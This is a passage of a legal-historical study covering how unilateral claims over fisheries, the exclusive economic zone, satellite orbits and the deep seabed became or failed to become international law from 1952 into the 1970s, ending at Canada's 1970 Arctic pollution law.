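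On 18 August 1952 Chile, Ecuador and Peru turned their separate claims into a joint one, the Santiago Declaration. *Declaration on the maritime zone* (1952), as the text is titled in the United Nations Treaty Series, begins with the duty of governments to secure food and economic resources for their peoples. The three governments reasoned that the existing territorial sea was too narrow to conserve the marine life off their coasts, so they proclaimed that each of them had "exclusive sovereignty and jurisdiction" over the sea and the seabed beneath it to at least 200 nautical miles. They left foreign ships only "innocent and inoffensive passage".

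This last clause worried naval powers as much as the fishing claim did. Innocent passage is the limited right of foreign ships to pass through a territorial sea. Submarines must travel on the surface, and aircraft have no right to fly over. If every coastal state had adopted the Santiago text, navies would have lost their freedom of movement across more than a third of the ocean.

In the *Joint Declaration Concerning Fishing Problems In The South Pacific*, also in the United Nations Treaty Series, the three governments warned that new fishing methods threatened to exhaust some stocks. But they were also protecting local companies from competitors. According to Armanet's *Economic interest underlying first declaration maritime zone*, Ecuadorian firms mainly wanted to keep American boats away from the tuna.

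Whaling shows how the two motives combined. Foreign factory ships processed whales at sea, whereas a local land station could take only the whales its boats could bring back. In their *Regulations For Maritime Hunting Operations In The Waters Of The South Pacific*, the three governments argued that land stations therefore limited the hunt automatically, and that the stations also used the meat and bones as well as the blubber. The conservation argument was plausible, and it favoured the kind of whaling that a coastal state could do from its own shore.

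### Seizures and American compensation

The claimants could enforce their zones because foreign boats entered them. In November 1954 Peru seized several ships from the whaling fleet of the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis and released them after his insurers paid a $3 million fine. Peru and Ecuador also seized American tuna boats that fished without their licences. Ecuador alone seized about fifty in 1971.

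The United States protested, and in 1954 Congress passed the Fishermen's Protective Act. If a foreign state seized an American boat under a claim that the United States did not recognise, the owner could pay the fine and the US Treasury would refund it. The State Department was then supposed to recover the money from the foreign government.

The act let boat owners refuse foreign licences without bearing the whole cost. This helped to keep American practice consistent with American protests, so no one could say that the United States had acquiesced. But the act did not stop the seizures. Ecuador collected its fines, American taxpayers paid them, and neither country had to give up its legal position.

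### Two conferences without a limit

The United Nations tried to settle the matter at a conference in Geneva in 1958. The conference adopted a convention that confirmed freedom of fishing on the high seas, but it did not settle where the high seas began, because delegates disagreed about the width of the territorial sea. They also disagreed about whether a coastal state could control fishing beyond its territorial sea.

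At a second conference, in 1960, the United States and Canada proposed a six-mile territorial sea and a further six miles of exclusive fishing. Brazil, Cuba and Uruguay added a clause for countries that depended heavily on fish. It would have let them claim a preferential share of a stock outside the twelve miles if its total catch needed a limit. The combined proposal failed by one vote.

The near-agreement still influenced what states did. Many, including Britain in 1964, adopted a twelve-mile fishing zone, and by the mid-1960s the distant-water fishing states had stopped objecting. Governments had also begun to treat fishing rights separately from the territorial sea, so a state could control the fish in a strip of water without claiming sovereignty over the ships that crossed it.

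### Iceland and the cod wars

Iceland extended its claim in stages. A 1901 treaty between Britain and Denmark, which then ruled Iceland, set the exclusive fishing limit at three miles. In 1948 the Icelandic parliament authorised fishing controls over the whole continental shelf. The government explained that protection should increase as fishing gear became more efficient. It ended the treaty in 1951 and announced a four-mile limit the next year, measured from straight baselines like those the Court had just approved for Norway.

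After the 1958 conference failed, Iceland extended its fishing limit to twelve miles. British trawlers kept fishing inside the new limit with naval protection, leading to confrontations known as the first cod war. Britain gave up its objection in an exchange of notes in March 1961, in return for three years of restricted access to part of the zone. Iceland said it would keep seeking control of the whole shelf. It promised six months' notice of any extension, and both sides agreed that either could take a dispute over an extension to the International Court.

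Iceland announced a 50-mile limit in 1971, to take effect in September 1972, and Britain went to the Court. In August 1972 the judges ordered Iceland not to enforce the limit against British boats for the time being, and Britain to keep its catch below 170,000 tons a year. Iceland denied that the Court had jurisdiction and refused to appear. Its patrol boats cut the nets of British trawlers, and Britain sent in warships again. In November 1973 the governments agreed on a two-year truce, based on an estimated British catch of 130,000 tons a year.

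### What the Court left open in 1974

In the *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case* (1974), the International Court of Justice ruled without Iceland's participation. It found that two ideas from the 1960 proposal had become customary law. A coastal state could have an exclusive fishing zone of twelve miles, and a state with a special dependence on fishing could claim a preferential share beyond that. Iceland clearly qualified for such a share, but its regulations went further and banned all foreign fishing out to 50 miles.

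The Court reasoned that a preferential right assumes that others have rights too. British boats had fished off Iceland for centuries, and ports such as Hull, Grimsby and Fleetwood relied on those waters. Iceland had to take reasonable account of these interests and could not override them by decree. The judges held by ten votes to four that Iceland could not enforce its 50-mile limit against Britain, and told the two governments to negotiate.

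In its first request, Britain had asked the International Court of Justice for a broader ruling that the limit had no basis in international law and was therefore invalid. This would have undermined the limit against every other state as well. The Court did not answer the request, but five of the ten judges in the majority explained why they would not have supported such a ruling. In their *Joint Separate Opinion*, Forster, Bengzon and colleagues (1974) accepted that states no longer objected to a twelve-mile zone, but they saw no rule that forbade a wider one.

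They supported this by counting states. Between 30 and 35 coastal states had already extended their fishing limits beyond twelve miles, and another 20 to 25 had backed wider zones in declarations or proposals. Together these were more than half of all maritime states, while Britain could cite only about 24 countries in favour of a twelve-mile maximum. Important fishing nations had protested against the wider zones, but most states had not. African governments had jointly endorsed zones of up to 200 miles, and China had recognised the claims of Peru and Argentina.

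Even some supporters of the old limit had not kept to it. Forster and colleagues pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had secured preferential or exclusive fishing well beyond twelve miles from their shores. The two countries did this through agreements with other fishing states, but unilateral measures had made those agreements necessary. France had also created an 80-mile conservation zone off French Guiana in 1972.

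The count is weakest where it includes states that had only made proposals. The Court as a whole treated proposals for the next law of the sea conference as evidence of what states wanted, not of existing law. The five judges replied that a government that proposes a 200-mile zone for itself can hardly protest when another state creates one. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a general prohibition existed, though it does not prove that the wider zone was already lawful.

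Judge Ignacio-Pinto, who voted against the judgment, called the Court's answer to Britain "evasive". He thought Iceland had plainly broken the law, and suspected the majority of wanting to guide the diplomats then meeting in Caracas. His complaint has some force, because Britain had asked a direct question about general law. But state practice was divided, and to rule for all states, the Court would have had to find a general rule supporting one side.

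Britain gained little from its victory. In October 1975, a month before the truce expired, Iceland extended its limit to 200 miles. British frigates and Icelandic patrol boats collided repeatedly in the last cod war. Iceland broke off diplomatic relations in February 1976 and threatened to close the NATO base at Keflavik, which the Western allies needed to watch Soviet submarines. In June Britain accepted a six-month agreement that limited it to an average of 24 trawlers a day in the zone. When the agreement ended, Britain was about to introduce its own 200-mile fishing zone.

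### The exchange at the third conference

The third UN conference on the law of the sea ran from 1973 to 1982. The naval powers wanted a territorial sea of no more than twelve miles, but even that would bring more than a hundred straits, including Gibraltar, Hormuz and Malacca, under the sovereignty of the states bordering them. The naval powers needed a right of passage through these straits that no coastal state could suspend. Most coastal states cared more about fish, oil and gas.

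Both sides could get most of what they wanted by dividing the powers that the Santiago Declaration had grouped together as sovereignty. Kenya had proposed such a division in the early 1970s under the name "exclusive economic zone", and several Latin American states favoured a similar "patrimonial sea". The coastal state would have the right to the resources, while foreign ships and aircraft would keep their freedom of navigation and overflight.

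Delegates treated the convention as a package and tried to reach consensus on all of it before taking any vote. The final text allows almost no reservations, so a state cannot join to gain fishing rights and reject the rules on straits. This gave each side some assurance that the other would not take the benefits of the bargain without making its concessions. The package also contained rules for mining the deep seabed, and the United States later withdrew its support because of them.

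Under the 1982 convention, a coastal state has sovereign rights over the natural resources of the water and seabed out to 200 miles. It also has jurisdiction over artificial islands, marine research and environmental protection. Every state keeps the freedom to sail, fly and lay cables there. Ships and aircraft have a separate right of "transit passage" through international straits.

The coastal state also has duties to set a catch limit, prevent overfishing, and give other states access to any part of the limit that its own fleet cannot catch. But it decides both the limit and how much its fleet can catch, so it has considerable control over whether there is any surplus to share.

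### The American reversal

The United States created a 200-mile fishing zone in April 1976, before the conference had finished. Soviet and Japanese fleets were fishing heavily off its coasts, and American coastal fishermen wanted them out. The tuna industry had the opposite interest because its boats fished off Latin America. Congress sided largely with the coastal fishermen but excluded tuna. Canada, the Soviet Union, Japan and members of the European Community all adopted 200-mile fishing zones within little more than a year.

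The leading opponents could no longer credibly resist the 200-mile claim once they had made it themselves. On 12 May 1976, a month after the American law, Chile, Ecuador and Peru registered the Santiago Declaration with the United Nations, nearly 24 years after signing it.

On 10 March 1983 Reagan proclaimed a full exclusive economic zone, with rights over minerals and other economic uses as well as fish (Reagan, 1983). He had refused to sign the convention because of its seabed mining rules, but he offered other countries the same exchange as the convention. The United States would recognise their rights off their coasts as long as they respected American rights to sail and fly there. He warned that the country would not "acquiesce in unilateral acts" that restricted those freedoms (Reagan Library, 1983).

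The American proclamation claimed less than the convention allowed. Reagan accepted that other states could control foreign marine research, but he did not claim that right for the United States because he wanted to encourage such research. He also continued to leave out tuna. The White House (1983) explained that the United States neither recognised nor asserted jurisdiction over these fish, because they migrate too widely for one state to manage. The government could not have claimed the tuna off California and still denied Ecuador's right to the tuna off its own coast. Congress ended this exception in 1990.

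### Custom by 1985

Libya and Malta had asked the International Court to help divide the continental shelf between them. Both had signed the 1982 convention, but it was not yet in force, so the judges had to apply customary international law. Libya argued that troughs in the seabed, more than 1,000 metres deep in places, marked the natural end of Malta's shelf. Malta replied that distance from the coast now mattered more than geology.

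The International Court of Justice (1985) agreed with Malta on this point. The court called it "incontestable" that state practice had made the exclusive economic zone part of customary law. Because a state's rights in the zone include the seabed, the judges concluded that distance had to count for the continental shelf as well. They held that the shape and geology of the seabed did not affect a state's title within 200 miles of its coast. A country with a steep coast, such as Chile or Peru, could therefore have rights to the minerals that Truman's doctrine had not given it.

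The judges did not list the practice they relied on or go through each part of the court's 1969 test. They added only that Libya had seemed to accept the zone while negotiating the case. This was brief proof of custom, but the state practice was strong. The distant-water fishing powers, whose interests the zone harmed most, had by then created 200-mile zones themselves. The law on fishing limits had been too unsettled for a general ruling in 1974, so the change took about a decade once those powers stopped resisting.

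What states accepted differed from the Santiago claim on almost every point:

| Subject | Santiago Declaration, 1952 | Exclusive economic zone |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the water | Exclusive sovereignty | Sovereign rights over resources, with full sovereignty only in the territorial sea |
| Width | At least 200 miles | At most 200 miles |
| Fish | Exclusive control | Coastal state manages the catch and shares any surplus |
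| Seabed | Exclusive sovereignty | Sovereign rights over its resources |
| Foreign ships | Innocent passage | Freedom of navigation |
| Foreign aircraft | No right mentioned | Freedom of overflight |

The claimants later adjusted their positions. Chile adopted a twelve-mile territorial sea in 1986, according to *Chile 2023* (2023), a compilation of the country's maritime claims. When Peru took Chile to court over their sea boundary, it claimed "exclusive sovereign rights" out to 200 miles, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the 2014 judgment. This wording is close to that of the 1982 convention.

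### Who lost

The distant-water fleets suffered the most direct losses. Britain had told the Court that its trawlers could not profitably move to other North Atlantic grounds, and that exclusion from Icelandic waters would cause widespread unemployment. Hull, Grimsby and Fleetwood declined sharply as fishing ports after 1976. Japanese, Soviet and Spanish crews also had to leave grounds they had fished freely or buy access to them.

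Poorer coastal states had a strong argument against these fleets. A delegate whose speech appears in the records of AALCO, a legal consultative body of Asian and African states, said that a country's rights should not depend on its scientific and technological progress, or the gap between rich and poor countries would widen. The new zone protected countries without large fleets, but it gave the most sea to those with long coastlines and scattered islands, whether they were rich or poor. The United States, France and Australia now have the largest zones.

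About thirty landlocked states, many of them among the poorest, received no zone. They had been free to fish from three miles off any shore, but now that freedom began at 200 miles. The convention entitles them to a fair share of the surplus in their region, but they must negotiate the terms with the coastal states. The same AALCO delegate was concerned about the rift this issue had opened between landlocked and other developing countries. Both groups had an interest in restraining foreign fleets, but their interests differed over who would own the fish afterwards.

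## Orbit and the deep seabed, 1957 to 1994

Coastal states could argue that the waters they claimed lay next to their land. Orbit and the deep ocean floor lie beyond every coast, and in the 1950s hardly any state could reach them. Individual states were already acting in both places when governments began negotiating common rules for them at the United Nations. Within ten years, governments accepted that satellites could fly freely over other countries. Claims to the geostationary orbit failed, but the industrial states' attempt to license seabed mining had mixed results.

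### Satellites over foreign territory

In the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments confirmed that every state has complete sovereignty over the air above its territory, but they did not agree how high that sovereignty reaches. Any satellite launch would raise the question, because a satellite in orbit soon passes over most of the world's countries.

The Eisenhower administration had a particular interest in the answer because it planned to photograph the Soviet Union from space. A secret policy paper of May 1955 recommended launching a small scientific satellite first, partly to set a precedent for free passage. That July the White House announced a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme due to start in 1957. The Soviet Union soon announced one too, so other governments had about two years' notice.

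The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957 without asking other states for permission, and no state protested. Four days later Donald Quarles, the US deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States a favour by establishing freedom of passage in space.

The Soviet reaction to American spying is better evidence that states accepted satellites overhead than their silence about Sputnik. That silence is modest evidence, because Sputnik only sent out radio beeps and harmed nobody. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and protested that it had violated Soviet airspace. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory three months later, and Moscow did not claim that they had entered its territory. In 1962 it asked the UN to condemn the use of satellites for intelligence, but it dropped the demand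 the next year, when it had spy satellites of its own. The state with the strongest reason to object to satellites overhead had thus objected only to their use for spying.

In his dissent in the 1969 *North Sea* cases, Judge Manfred Lachs, who had chaired the UN's legal subcommittee on outer space, used satellites as an example of how fast law can form. He pointed out that the launching states had sought no permission and that other states had not protested. The freedom to orbit satellites over other countries was also easy to accept because it gave the superpowers no exclusive rights, and any other state could use it once it was able to launch a satellite.

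### The Outer Space Treaty

On 20 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1721, which commended to states the principles that international law applies in outer space and that all states may freely explore and use outer space but not appropriate it. In December 1963 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1962, which repeated and expanded these principles. Cheng based his theory of "instant" custom on these two resolutions. Governments soon stopped relying on that theory because they wrote the principles into the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and took effect that October.

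Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes outer space free for all states to explore and use without discrimination. Exploration and use must be for the benefit of all countries and are "the province of all mankind". But the treaty has no mechanism for sharing benefits, and the space powers have generally treated this phrase as a broad aim.

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, outer space "is not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty ...". A state may put a satellite in an orbit, but it does not acquire the orbit by keeping the satellite there.

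Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which was already planning commercial communications satellites. It lets companies operate in space, but their government must authorise and continually supervise them and is internationally responsible for what they do. Under Article VIII, the state that has registered a space object keeps jurisdiction over it and anyone aboard. Ownership of the object does not change when it goes into space. A state can thus control its own equipment and people without controlling any territory, much as it controls ships that fly its flag.

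The treaty does not specify where airspace ends and outer space begins. It also does not settle whether someone who extracts minerals in space owns them, a question that recent national space mining laws address.

### The equatorial states' claim

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it appears to stand still and a ground antenna can point at it permanently. This geostationary orbit is a single ring, and satellites close together on the same frequencies interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, mostly protected whoever had registered a use first.

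Colombia told a General Assembly committee in 1975 that states could exercise sovereignty over the part of the geostationary orbit above them, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. On 3 December 1976, equatorial states made the claim jointly in Bogotá. The *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), as published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, lists Brazil, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire as signatories. The Denver Journal of International Law and Policy's *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* counts Brazil only as an observer.

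The equatorial states argued that the geostationary orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, so it belongs to the planet and is not part of outer space. They also described the orbit as a scarce natural resource and cited General Assembly resolutions on states' sovereignty over their natural resources. Finally, they argued that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty could not apply to the orbit because nobody had defined outer space.

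In practice, the signatories wanted a veto over satellites kept above their territory. They held that anyone keeping a satellite above an equatorial state needed its prior permission and had to follow its law, and that satellites already there had acquired no right to stay. They did not object to satellites that passed through, and they accepted that the parts of the orbit above the open sea were the common heritage of mankind.

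The physical argument would also apply to the Moon and every other satellite, since gravity holds them in orbit too, and hardly anything near the Earth would then be in outer space. That gravity comes from the whole planet, and the country underneath contributes very little of it. The lack of a definition gives the claim little support either, since the uncertainty concerns a border near 100 kilometres and the orbit is 36,000 kilometres up. The signatories were willing to let satellites cross freely at far lower altitudes, which is hard to reconcile with sovereignty that extends upwards from the ground. The resolutions they cited concern a state's own resources, so they cannot establish that the orbit belonged to anyone. Brazil, Ecuador and Uganda had already joined the treaty that they were now trying to avoid.

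The signatories made a stronger point about fairness. They called the existing arrangement a "technological partition of the orbit" and said it amounted to national appropriation under another name. An operator can use a position for many years and then replace its satellite there, which leaves latecomers with poorer choices. This is a good reason to change how the ITU allocates positions, but not a reason for equatorial countries to own them. Most developing countries are not on the equator and would have had to ask those countries for permission as well.

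States with satellites and parties to the 1967 treaty "vigorously rejected" the claim, according to the Space Studies Institute. When Colombia repeated its position at an ITU conference in 2015, seventeen states, including the United States, Japan, France and Britain, replied that such claims "cannot be recognized", as the ITU recorded. The equatorial states had no means of putting pressure on their opponents, because they could not remove a satellite the way Peru and Iceland could seize a trawler or cut its nets.

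The equatorial states obtained some wording on access. ITU members had already agreed in 1973 that the geostationary orbit was a limited natural resource and that countries should have equitable access to it. In 1982 they added that access should take account of the special needs of developing countries and "the geographical situation of particular countries". The second phrase acknowledged the equatorial states, but it gives no state a right over any position. In 1988 ITU members adopted a plan that reserves at least one orbital position for every member in certain frequency bands. This was a real gain, but it went to all countries, and many developing states far from the equator had campaigned for it.

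Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists its segment of the orbit as national territory, subject to international law, but in its diplomacy the country turned from claiming territory to seeking access to the orbit. *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst 2002), a column in the satellite trade press, said that the world had not taken the declaration seriously but that Colombia's new proposals raised real questions. By then companies and governments were filing for so many "paper satellites" that they might never build that newcomers had trouble finding a place.

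### The Moon Agreement

States also tried to set rules for minerals in space before anyone could mine them. The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement by consensus in December 1979. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind and bars anyone from owning resources that are still in place. The parties promised to set up an international regime when mining was about to become feasible. The regime would share the benefits fairly, with special attention to developing countries and to countries that had contributed to exploration.

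The Moon Agreement took effect in 1984, after Austria, Chile, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Uruguay ratified it. The United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed it. Campaigners for space settlement lobbied the US Senate against it, arguing that no company would invest under rules that states had yet to write. The treaty binds its few parties, but it is poor evidence of customary international law because the states able to reach the Moon stayed out.

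### Pardo's speech

The idea of a common heritage had gained much more support at sea. The deep ocean floor attracted little legal attention before the 1960s. Lawyers generally gave it the same status as the water above, which every state may enter and none may claim, according to The Maritime Executive's *Howard Hughes and the Strange Legal History of the Ocean Floor*. Interest grew when surveys found large fields of manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese.

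Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, raised the matter on 1 November 1967 in a long speech, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). He relied on estimates by the American mining engineer John Mero that nodules in the Pacific held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, and enough nickel for 150,000. Pardo thought existing law encouraged states with the right technology to take the seabed, which would lead to a scramble greater than the colonial one for Africa and Asia. He also warned that unlimited mining would depress prices for countries that exported the same minerals mined on land. That afternoon he proposed a treaty and an international agency to manage the seabed for everyone.

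Some of these ideas were already in circulation. Pardo quoted a resolution, passed in July by a world conference of lawyers, that called the high seas the "common heritage of all mankind". It urged the UN to proclaim that seabed minerals "appertain to the United Nations and are subject to its jurisdiction and control", which was Truman's 1945 formula with the UN in place of the United States.

Pardo also read out a complaint from a US congressman, who thought the existing law was reasonable and asked, "why the rush?" The congressman was closer to the truth about the timing, since Pardo was considering whether large-scale mining could start within a decade and still no one has mined the deep seabed commercially.

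### The moratorium and the principles

The UN General Assembly (1969) declared that, until an international regime existed, states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and that no claim to it "shall be recognized". The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States voted against the resolution, and the State Department's legal adviser, John Stevenson, told the Senate that it was only a recommendation. Nearly half of the states, including states that might mine, voted against it or abstained, so the resolution did not show general agreement that the law forbade mining.

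A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) with broader support, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. This time the United States voted in favour. The text declared this part of the seabed and its resources to be the common heritage of mankind. No state or person could appropriate any of this or acquire rights "incompatible with the international regime to be established".

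Governments could support the common heritage principle because they had not agreed what it meant. In the UN General Assembly in 1969, Brazil had answered delegations that thought "common heritage" had no legal content. Stevenson later told Congress that common heritage did not mean common property. But the Chilean lawyer Biggs pointed out in *Deepsea's Adventures* (1975) that the Spanish and French texts use *patrimonio* and *patrimoine*, words that suggest property. Most developing countries held that the principle prohibited mining outside a common regime, while the United States held that only a treaty it accepted could give the principle a definite meaning.

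### A company stakes a claim

The disagreement became practical on 15 November 1974, when the American company Deepsea Ventures sent the US Secretary of State a claim to a nodule field in the eastern Pacific. The area covered 60,000 square kilometres, at depths of 2,300 to 5,000 metres, and the company intended to give up half of it later. It said it had explored for more than ten years and spent about $20 million. It claimed only the exclusive right to mine there, not the seabed, and asked the government to protect that right diplomatically. It also recorded its *Notice of Discovery and Claim of Exclusive Mining Rights* (1975), as if it were registering an ordinary mine, at county offices in Virginia and Delaware.

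The company's lawyer, Northcutt Ely, argued that before 1945 states had acquired exclusive rights to pearls and sponges outside their territorial waters by using them, and that this rule still applied to the deep seabed. He also called mining a freedom of the high seas and argued, much as Turkey had in *Lotus*, that whatever international law does not forbid is allowed. To argue that a few powerful states could create customary law, he quoted Lauterpacht's view that the importance of the states involved matters more than their number.

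Biggs replied that those earlier rights had always gone to the nearest coastal state, not the first discoverer. He thought that two states could no longer make law for 150, and that the resolutions were at least some evidence of what most states accepted. He also noted that the company had sent copies of its claim to the ambassadors of twelve industrialised or communist states but to none from a developing country.

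The State Department refused to grant or recognise exclusive rights and said that the law of the sea conference was the right place to develop the law, but that mining could go ahead meanwhile "as a freedom of the high seas". Refusing exclusive rights can be reconciled with allowing mining, since a trawler owns the fish it catches without owning the fishing ground. Biggs found the two positions incompatible, because a miner who takes nodules necessarily excludes others from them. The real difficulty was commercial, because without exclusive rights the company had no security against rivals.

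### Licences among allies

The US Congress tried to provide this security without claiming territory. Under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act (1980), no American may explore or mine the deep seabed without a licence, a permit or an equivalent foreign authorisation. The government disclaims sovereignty over and ownership of any part of the seabed, and relies on its authority over its own citizens and ships. An American licence excludes only other Americans and the nationals of "reciprocating states", countries that pass compatible laws and agree to respect American licences.

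Congress presented the law as temporary. It cited the 1970 declaration, delayed commercial mining until 1988, and provided for a fund to share revenue with other countries under a future treaty. Congress also used the law to tell the diplomats still negotiating that treaty what it wanted, above all guaranteed access for Americans and terms that would let existing operations continue profitably.

West Germany passed a similar law in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, and Japan in 1982. The Soviet Union, which was outside the Western group, also legislated in 1982. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed in September 1982 on how to handle overlapping sites. In August 1984 those four reached a wider understanding with Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands that none of them would license a site another had already licensed.

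The US government issued four exploration licences in 1984, all for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. Three of the four consortia included foreign companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026). Companies from nearly all of the eight countries had invested in the consortia, which helps to explain the choice of partners.

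The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, declared in 1979 that unilateral laws and "mini-treaties" on seabed mining were unlawful, relying mainly on the 1970 declaration. The Preparatory Commission, which was planning the new seabed agency, declared in 1985 that no one should recognise claims made outside the convention. The U.S. government (1986) repeated in a diplomatic note that its law asserted no sovereignty or exclusive rights over any area.

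### Part XI of the 1982 convention

The developing countries had meanwhile obtained much of what they wanted in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction (the "Area") and its resources the common heritage of mankind. No state or company may acquire rights to the minerals except under the convention, and an International Seabed Authority acts on behalf of mankind as a whole, as Odunton (2012), then its head, explained in a speech.

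Part XI also established the Enterprise, a mining company owned by the Authority. An applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep one half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The convention's members would finance the Enterprise's first mine, and private miners might have to sell the Enterprise their technology. A production ceiling, tied to world demand for nickel, protected countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Zaire and Zambia.

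Reagan rejected these terms and also objected that three-quarters of the members could later change the system for everyone. When the conference voted on 30 April 1982, 130 states supported the convention and 17 abstained, including Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it.

The conference had made one important concession to investors before the vote. A separate resolution let "pioneer investors" that had already spent at least $30 million register a site and explore it exclusively before the convention took effect. France, Japan, India and the Soviet Union all registered sites or sponsored companies that did. Broadus and Hoagland interviewed officials from all the commercial consortia for *Conflict Resolution* (1984), which describes states and companies manoeuvring for mine sites both inside and outside the convention.

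In 1987 the Soviet Union and the governments of the Western consortia settled the remaining overlaps between the Soviet site and the consortia's sites. Although the Soviet Union denied that the consortia's licences were valid, it drew its own site to avoid the areas they covered, so the licences had more practical effect than the official declarations suggest.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

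By 1990 almost no industrialised state had ratified the convention, and the UN Secretary-General invited governments to informal talks about Part XI. In November 1993 the convention received its sixtieth ratification, so it was due to take effect a year later, with almost all its members developing countries. On 28 July 1994 states adopted the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994). They described it as implementing Part XI, but it prevails where the two conflict.

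| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the Authority's Council | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Usually two-thirds, but a majority within any of several interest groups can block |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it starts through joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners may have to sell it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise obtains it on the open market or through joint ventures |
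| Production | Ceiling tied to demand for nickel | No ceiling, and limits on subsidies |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of a contract | Due only once commercial production begins |
| Later changes | Three-quarters of members could impose a new system | Amendments need the Council's approval |

The parties also guaranteed a Council seat to the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect, which meant the United States. They kept the common heritage principle, the ban on appropriation and the reserved areas. The Authority was established on 16 November 1994, with headquarters in Kingston, Jamaica.

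### Did the licences work as pressure?

Unilateral licensing largely failed to create law, though it may have worked as a bargaining tactic. Eight states agreed to respect one another's licences, but more than a hundred denied that such licences were valid, so there was no general practice that could have become custom. However, the United States had never asked the whole world to treat its licences as exclusive. It claimed a freedom to mine, and the dispute over whether that freedom exists continued after 1994.

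The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* argues that the Part XI regime could not bind the United States even as customary law, because the United States rejected it from the start. This persistent-objector argument is reasonable against the Authority's rules but weaker against the ban on appropriation, which the United States supported in 1970 and repeated in its own law.

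The case for the second half is that the results closely resemble American demands. In 1980 Congress asked for access on reasonable terms, protection for existing investors and limits on the discretion of any international body. The 1994 Agreement provides all three. It lets the old consortia qualify as miners if their government certifies that they had spent $30 million.

However, the American law and several matching ones were already in force when the conference refused most of Reagan's amendments in 1982, and the main concessions did not come until twelve years later. In the meantime, metal prices had stayed too low for seabed mining to be profitable, so a licence to explore a site was not much of a threat. The Cold War had also ended, and many developing countries had moved away from state planning. The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of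 Part XI* (1994) cites political and economic changes, including "market-oriented approaches".

Refusing to ratify the convention gave the industrial states more leverage. Without them, the remaining members would have had to pay for an Authority that had no miners to regulate. The industrial states' mining technology also mattered. During the negotiations, a United Nations conference paper had already stated that the Authority would need a "special relationship" with those who possessed the technology. Licensing probably helped secure protection for the pioneer investors in 1982, when companies still expected to mine soon, but staying out of the convention did more to change Part XI.

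America's partners then left the arrangement. Germany joined the convention in 1994, and Belgium, the last of the seven, joined in 1998. As members, they must not recognise mining rights acquired outside the Authority. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention. The American law of 1980 therefore remains in force, and the government is again processing applications under it. Two of the four licences issued in 1984 are still in force, and Lockheed Martin holds both. In 2017 the agency that issues them acknowledged that "any rights a U.S. company may have domestically are not secured internationally", according to the Congressional Research Service.

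## Claims made to prevent harm, 1970 to 2016

Claims to the continental shelf, the 200-mile zone, the geostationary orbit and the deep seabed were about who could take or occupy something valuable. In 1970 Canada claimed the power to regulate foreign ships up to 100 miles from its Arctic coast because it feared an oil spill there, but it did not claim to own anything in those waters. Canada, the United States and the European Union later acted unilaterally for similar reasons against overfishing, oil spills and aircraft emissions. Such rules usually burden foreigners less than exclusion would, but foreigners must then obey a government in which they have no say.

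### The *Manhattan* and the Arctic waters act

After oil companies found oil at Prudhoe Bay in northern Alaska in 1968, they wanted to know whether tankers could carry it east through the Northwest Passage, the sea route between Canada's Arctic islands. The American tanker *Manhattan* made trial voyages in 1969 and 1970. It got through, but icebreakers had to free it many times and the ice punctured its hull (Solski, *The Genesis of Article 234 of the UNCLOS*, 2021). In February 1970 another tanker, the *Arrow*, ran aground off Nova Scotia and polluted the coast.

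Existing treaties did little to prevent such a wreck in the Arctic. A convention adopted in Brussels in 1969 let a coastal state act against a foreign ship on the high seas, but presumably only after an accident. A second convention made shipowners pay for oil damage, but capped the amount unless they were at fault. Canada cast the only vote against it, according to *Arctic Anti-Pollution* (1971), an editorial comment in the American Journal of International Law.

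Canada's territorial sea was three miles wide in 1969, and the *Manhattan* planned to stay on the high seas beyond it. Canadian governments had long called the waters between the islands "Canadian" without giving a legal basis. Many Canadians wanted a declaration of sovereignty, but Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's government chose to claim only the powers it needed to prevent pollution. Solski observes that this achieved much of what sovereignty would have and was less controversial.

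Canada's Parliament passed the Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act in June 1970. It banned the dumping of waste and let the government set up safety zones where it could regulate the hulls, fuel tanks and equipment of foreign ships and require them to take a pilot or an icebreaker escort. The government could turn away ships that did not comply and order the destruction of a ship or cargo that threatened to pollute.

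### Canada avoids the Court

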